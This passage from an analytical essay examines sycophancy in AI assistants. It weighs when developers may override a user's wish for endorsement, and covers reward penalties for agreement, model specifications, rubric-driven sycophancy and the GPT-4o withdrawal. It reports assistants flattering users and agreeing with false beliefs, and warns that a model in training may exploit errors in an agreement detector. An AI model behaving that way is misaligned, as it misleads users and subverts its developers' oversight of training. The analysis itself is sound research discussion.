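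This is evidence against a large average effect of memory, good or bad. We can conclude little from it about personalized validation, because the researchers did not match the amount of validation to what each person wanted. No published trial appears to have done so.

The experiments with profiles and memories show that personalization can make models more sycophantic, but they did not measure the effect on people who read the responses. Separate experiments show that sycophantic assistants can make people less willing to apologise and slightly less satisfied with their social lives, but those researchers assigned the assistants regardless of what each person wanted. We can therefore only infer that personalization harms users by making models more sycophantic. The average harm may be small, since a rise of 7 percentage points in inappropriate agreement is probably much smaller than the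 difference between the sycophantic and neutral assistants in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study. It could be larger for people who ask for reassurance many times a day, whom none of these experiments studied separately.

A randomised trial of whether validation does more good to the people who want it most would need about 1,600 people in each of two conditions, or more than twice as many as took part in the three-week study. That would give researchers a good chance of detecting that validation helps one half of users by 0.2 standard deviations more than the other half.

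## Setting a preference aside

Suppose a developer knows that Dana picks V over B whenever a friend has hurt her, and trains the assistant to give her B anyway. The usual argument for overriding her choice has four premises:

1. Users choose replies that take their side.
2. In some cases, these replies leave them worse off by their own considered standards.
3. The developer can tell which cases these are.
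4. Overriding the choice costs users less than complying with it.

The argument needs all four, and each faces a serious objection.

### How much users want endorsement

A small majority chose the sycophantic assistant in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. But extra sycophancy did not make ordinary assistants more popular, and annotators overall prefer agreement only slightly. Many people who pick V may be choosing it for its warmth, and might be just as happy with a warm reply that gave no verdict.

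If so, the preference to be overridden is weaker than the argument assumes. That hardly counts in favour of V, because a developer can disappoint a weak preference for endorsement without doing much harm. The argument matters most for people who would choose V even over an equally warm alternative, and researchers do not appear to have counted them.

### When a choice is a mistake

Economists usually infer what is good for people from what they choose. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, asked what to do when a person's choices conflict. They describe each choice by the set of options $X$ and a condition $d$, which is anything that affects the choice without changing the options, such as the time of day. If $C(X,d)$ is what the person would choose, then $x$ is unambiguously better than $y$ when

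$$y \notin C(X,d) \quad \text{for every } (X,d) \text{ in which both } x \text{ and } y \text{ are available.}$$

An option $x$ is unambiguously better than $y$ if the person never picks $y$ when they could have $x$. If Dana picks V at night and B the next morning, neither is unambiguously better, and the developer has no grounds for overriding her.

To get a ranking, someone has to discard one of the two choices. Bernheim and Rangel allow this when separate evidence shows that the person misunderstood the options or failed to process the information available. Disapproval of the choice is not enough. Dana's choice of V could be discarded if there were evidence that she took V for an impartial verdict, a mistake that participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments made. Her choice would stand if she knew that the assistant had heard only her side and she just wanted company in her anger.

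Some users seem to regret what they chose. Anthropic studied conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and found that users rated them more favourably than usual at the time. Ratings fell below the usual level when users appeared to have acted on Claude's value judgements or carried out actions it had scripted for them. But users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave high ratings. Later regret can therefore reveal some mistakes, but not those that also distort the user's later judgement.

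Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this way of finding mistakes assumes each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, which psychological errors distort. They argue that there is no good reason to believe in such an agent. Dana's choice in the morning may be no truer than her choice at night, when she could feel how much the missed birthday hurt. She may have no settled preference between V and B.

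This objection is persuasive about tone, where there may be no right answer, but less so about facts. If the friend's father was in hospital that week, Dana's choice of V rests on a false belief about what happened, whatever her deeper preferences are.

### Paternalism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, for their own good. B probably doesn't interfere with Dana at all. She can still end the friendship, and few people would call a friend paternalistic for declining to say she was right. However, a developer who quietly trains an assistant for hundreds of millions of people has far more influence than a friend.

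Whether withholding endorsement is paternalistic also depends on the developer's reason. The four-premise argument is paternalistic because it appeals to Dana's own good. An assistant might instead withhold endorsement because it doesn't know whether Dana was right, or because her friend's interests count too, and neither of those reasons is paternalistic.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill discusses a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain, the bystander should warn him and let him decide. An assistant nearly always has time to warn, so Mill's rule supports B. It does not support an assistant that refuses to help Dana write to her friend once she has heard the warning and made up her mind.

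### Telling the cases apart

Developers can measure an assistant's behaviour more easily than its effect on people. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an automatic classifier that checked whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked for personal guidance. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. The classifier did not measure which users were worse off as a result.

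Anthropic's study of distorted beliefs and actions also graded how vulnerable each user was, from a stable person with good support to someone in acute crisis. But a grader sees only the conversation, and Dana may never mention her sister, her job or her history of depression.

Even a fairly good classifier would make many mistakes, because serious harm is probably rare. Suppose V would do lasting harm in 5% of conversations like Dana's. If the classifier caught 80% of these and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, the share of flagged conversations in which V would really do harm would be

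$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.10} \approx 0.30.$$

For every three people it protected, the developer would override the preferences of seven who would have been fine. Some of the seven might be leaving an abusive partner, and could be in danger if the assistant made them doubt themselves.

When users want endorsement, the developer can largely avoid having to pick out the harmful cases by adopting a rule against unsupported verdicts. An assistant that has heard only one side of a quarrel lacks grounds for a confident verdict, whoever is asking, so it can follow the rule without guessing how vulnerable the user is.

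The same rule gives no reason to withhold validation, since Dana's message alone shows that her hurt makes sense. The rule doesn't help with people who seek reassurance excessively, because each answer may be true and the harm comes from repetition.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues show how to build an override into the reward. They require only that training does not make the assistant agree with false beliefs more often than the base model did. Among the policies that meet this condition, they look for the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced, to keep as much as possible of what the model learned from people's choices.

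They prove that there is exactly one such policy. For prompts that contain a false belief, a developer can reach it by replacing the reward $r$ with

$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda A(x,y),$$

where $A$ is 1 if the response agrees with the belief and 0 if it does not. The smallest penalty that works is

$$\lambda^{*} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base model's agreeing responses, $m_0$ is the average over its corrections, and $\beta$ is the strength of training.

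Suppose V and B are the only options, V endorses something false, and its reward is 0.20 higher than B's. The penalty is then 0.20, which cancels the difference. With more varied responses, the penalty depends on $\beta$. If every agreeing response scores 1, one correction in 20 scores 3, and the other corrections score 0, the penalty is about 0.33 at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 2$ it is zero, because training already reduces agreement without a penalty.

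The penalty is the same for every agreeing response, so training still favours clearer and kinder responses, both among those that agree and among those that correct the user. But the minimal penalty only stops training from adding sycophancy. If the base model gave V 90% of the time, the model trained with this penalty will too, and a developer who wants less sycophancy needs a larger penalty.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all of them. The single penalty keeps agreement steady on average, but agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score when selecting the best of several responses. Shapira and colleagues have not tested whether their smaller correction preserves more of the benefits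 of training than cruder methods.

The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, such as an AI judge, a small classifier or a probe that reads the model's internal activations. Shapira and colleagues warn that users often only imply what they believe, that soft endorsement is hard to distinguish from neutrality, and that the assistant may learn to exploit the detector's errors during training. For example, it might learn to ask Dana only questions that assume her friend was at fault.

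Their formula covers false beliefs, but nobody can label "I was right to end the friendship" simply false. To penalise V, a developer would need a different standard, such as endorsement without enough evidence.

### What developers have written down

Written principles can cover cases that have no factual answer. OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. In the February 2025 version, the assistant was meant to be a "firm sounding board" rather than a source of automatic praise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* (2025).

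In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, which it introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026). One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new version that also addresses overriding a user's preference. OpenAI writes that a model which optimizes for immediate approval fails to use its abilities where people most need them. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgement with its own, "risking paternalism or worse". The model should raise what the user may have overlooked, such as the chance that they will regret an angry email, and leave the decision to them. This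 is close to Mill's example of warning someone that a bridge is unsafe and letting them decide whether to cross.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style rules, and that style should now depend more on each user's preferences. The result is roughly a personalized tone with the same limits on flattery for everyone. Mowshowitz objects that some of the deleted guidance, including passages on kindness and loving humanity, was never about style. If he is right, users who need warmth but don't ask for it could get less of it.

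Anthropic similarly argues that excessive agreement may be what someone wants to hear but may put their long-term wellbeing at risk. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection, and criticises both flattery and paternalism. Claude may choose what to emphasise and put it compassionately, but should not mislead people. In Dana's case, this would rule out V's confident verdict and allow B's sympathy.

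Such principles do not guarantee the behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company trains its models towards the Spec and evaluates them against it. But *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the Spec already prohibited sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. OpenAI also acknowledges that its current models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. A quarrel is a difficult case when the model has heard only one side, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases.

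### When criteria for kindness reward agreement

A developer can turn principles into training by having an AI judge score responses against written criteria. The criteria may bring back the agreement that the developer wanted to remove, as the rubric for supportiveness did. That rubric was part of an experiment in which Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 20 values, including empathy and social harmony. From a list of 3,602 values found in real conversations, they deliberately picked ones likely to make a judge favour sycophancy.

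The social harmony rubric, for example, rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, the copies of the model trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of responses on average, compared with 36.93% for the copies trained on its opposite. This average gap was 2.95 percentage points, and the difference was in the same direction for all 20 values. The gap had been 0.34 points at step 10 and 1.66 at step 500, so it was still growing late in training.

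A copy trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately in 37.89% of responses. Emphasising the values raised this rate by about 2 percentage points, and emphasising their opposites lowered it by about 1. Most of the inappropriate agreement occurred even with the neutral judge, so changing the rubric would have solved only a small part of the problem.

When the researchers tried 20 randomly selected values instead, some increased agreement and others reduced it. Developers therefore can't assume that criteria for kindness are harmless, but they have no reason to think most of them cause sycophancy.

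### The cost of a dismissive or challenging reply

Dismissing someone's feelings can upset them further. Shenk and Fruzzetti (2011), in *The Impact of Validating and Invalidating Responses on Emotional Reactivity*, gave people stressful mental arithmetic and had an experimenter respond to the feelings they reported, either treating them as understandable or dismissing them. People whose feelings were dismissed showed more negative emotion, a higher heart rate and higher skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal.

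An assistant would be doing much the same if it told Dana a missed birthday was nothing to get upset about. B would not, because it tells her that her hurt makes sense. The experiment is therefore evidence against withholding validation, but it is little evidence about withholding endorsement. It also compared validation with dismissal, so the difference could be partly due to validation's calming effect.

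Trials of challenging assistants are evidence against the idea that most people need an assistant to agree with them. People enjoyed Hall and Hart's challenging chatbot less but felt they had learned more from it. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, emotional wellbeing was no worse with a challenging assistant. These results are averages, though, so some users could still have been badly hurt.

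B may hurt people high in rejection sensitivity more than others, since they might take it as a rejection. But it may also help them more, because they are more likely to see a forgotten birthday as deliberate, and endorsing that view would confirm it.

Suppose V raises the chance of losing a friendship by 2 percentage points, and the friendship is worth 100 good evenings. The expected loss from V is two evenings. Overriding the preference is worthwhile for someone who would lose half an evening to disappointment, but not for a sensitive person who would lose three. If V instead raises the sensitive person's chance of losing the friend by 4 points, the expected loss is four evenings, and overriding is worthwhile for them too. Nobody has measured the disappointment or the added risk in people with high and low sensitivity.

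### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

The best-known protest over the loss of a supportive assistant came in August 2025, after OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT on 7 August and removed GPT-4o from the menu without notice. The company had trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on tests designed to provoke them.

Many users complained that the new model was cold, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. In an interview that month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said some people had asked for the old behaviour back because nobody in their lives had ever supported them.

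Within about a day of GPT-5's launch, Altman promised to return GPT-4o to paying users. The following week, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, with small touches such as "Good question", and said its tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

The users' distress was real, but its cause is hard to identify. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides how much it agreed with users, and people had lost something familiar overnight. Those who complained publicly were probably among the most attached. OpenAI published no measurements of how users' wellbeing changed, so we can't tell from this episode whether they were better or worse off a few months later.

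It does show that overriding a preference can cause problems when people already rely on an assistant. A developer could reduce these problems by giving notice and making the change gradually. OpenAI's response suggests that a company can restore some warmth without restoring flattery, although the only evidence is the company's own tests.

Users can also leave. If Dana dislikes B enough to switch to a more flattering assistant, the override doesn't protect her, and she loses whatever else the first assistant did well.

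### A mode that users choose

One way to reduce the conflict is to let users decide in advance whether they want the assistant to challenge them. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, argue that providers should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that aims at long-term wellbeing instead of approval of the next reply.

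Users would pick a role for the assistant. A "concierge" carries out requests, a "collaborator" thinks a problem through with the user, and a "coach" challenges the user. The coach gives a brief reason for each challenge, based on the user's own goals or the evidence. The user can overrule it or switch roles at any time. If Dana chose the coach, she would have consented to its challenges, so they would not be paternalistic under Dworkin's definition.

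Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking about ambiguous signals from a romantic interest. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer each time, but weeks of such answers can keep the user from facing the truth. They suggest three ways to train a model to avoid this, in order of increasing cost:

- score each reply for features linked to wellbeing, such as helping the user live with uncertainty and keeping emotional support separate from endorsement;
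- train a second model to predict from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out;
- compare whole conversations by their later results, such as how much regret users report.

Researchers would first have to check whether the features in the method that needs the fewest resources predict better lives. The paper proposes these methods but does not test them.

Anderson and colleagues respond to four objections. One is that ordinary preference training gives most people what they want, while a wellbeing mode might feel intrusive. They reply that ordinary training can remain the default. Another is that long-term outcomes are hard to measure and that following up with users invades their privacy. They agree that this is difficult and propose collecting minimal data from volunteers. They add that companies already optimize for engagement, which may affect people's lives without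 anyone checking how.

They answer the charge of paternalism by saying that users choose the mode, see the reasons for it and can leave it. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. They also consider the objection that menus and warnings are enough without new training, and reply that a model trained for approval would keep undermining these features.

The reply about defaults leaves much of the objection unanswered. The people who opt in may be the ones who already want criticism, while Dana stays with the default. Ruth might choose the coach and use its criticism to confirm her belief that she drives people away. Or Dana might choose the coach on a calm Sunday and switch it off on the night of her birthday, when she needs it.

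A delay could help, for example if leaving the coach mode took effect only the next morning. Dana could agree to this in advance, as some gamblers do when they ban themselves from casinos. But the delay would limit her freedom that night more than Anderson and colleagues' proposal does, and it would be a bad rule for someone the coach had misunderstood.

Anderson and colleagues also want the assistant to watch for patterns such as repeated reassurance seeking, growing certainty based on weak evidence, or lost sleep. It could then slow down, point out the pattern and ask whether the user would like a different mode. This makes more sense than refusing outright, but the assistant would have to track intimate details that a user may not want it to remember.

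### Overriding endorsement but not validation

Much of the case for overriding a preference applies only to endorsement, and the experiment on dismissive responses suggests that withholding validation as well would upset Dana. But a training penalty can remove endorsement and keep validation only if its detector distinguishes them. Suppose the assistant can give V, B or a bare reply, N. N is B without the sympathy: "Could something have been going on for your friend that week?" The rewards for V, B and N are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, the base model gives each equally often, and $\beta$ is 5. The table shows how often the trained assistant would give each one.

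| Replies penalised | Penalty | V (endorses) | B (validates only) | N (neither) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| V only | 0.6 | 11% | 84% | 4% |
| V and B | 0.6 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| V and B | 1.0 | 24% | 9% | 67% |

When the detector flags only V, most users get B. When it also flags B because it misclassifies sympathy as agreement, the same penalty leaves V the most common reply, since V and B lose equal amounts. If the developer then raises the penalty to get rid of V, the assistant becomes cold and B almost disappears. A crude attempt to remove flattery could therefore produce the coldness that users complained about in August 2025.

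In some conversations, even validation is risky. Anderson and colleagues describe reports of users in delusional spirals, whose families said that ordinary supportive language had become part of the evidence for the delusion. If a man believes that his neighbours are following him, "anyone would be frightened in your position" might sound like confirmation that they are. An assistant could instead say that he sounds frightened and exhausted, ask whether he has slept, and encourage him to call someone he trusts.
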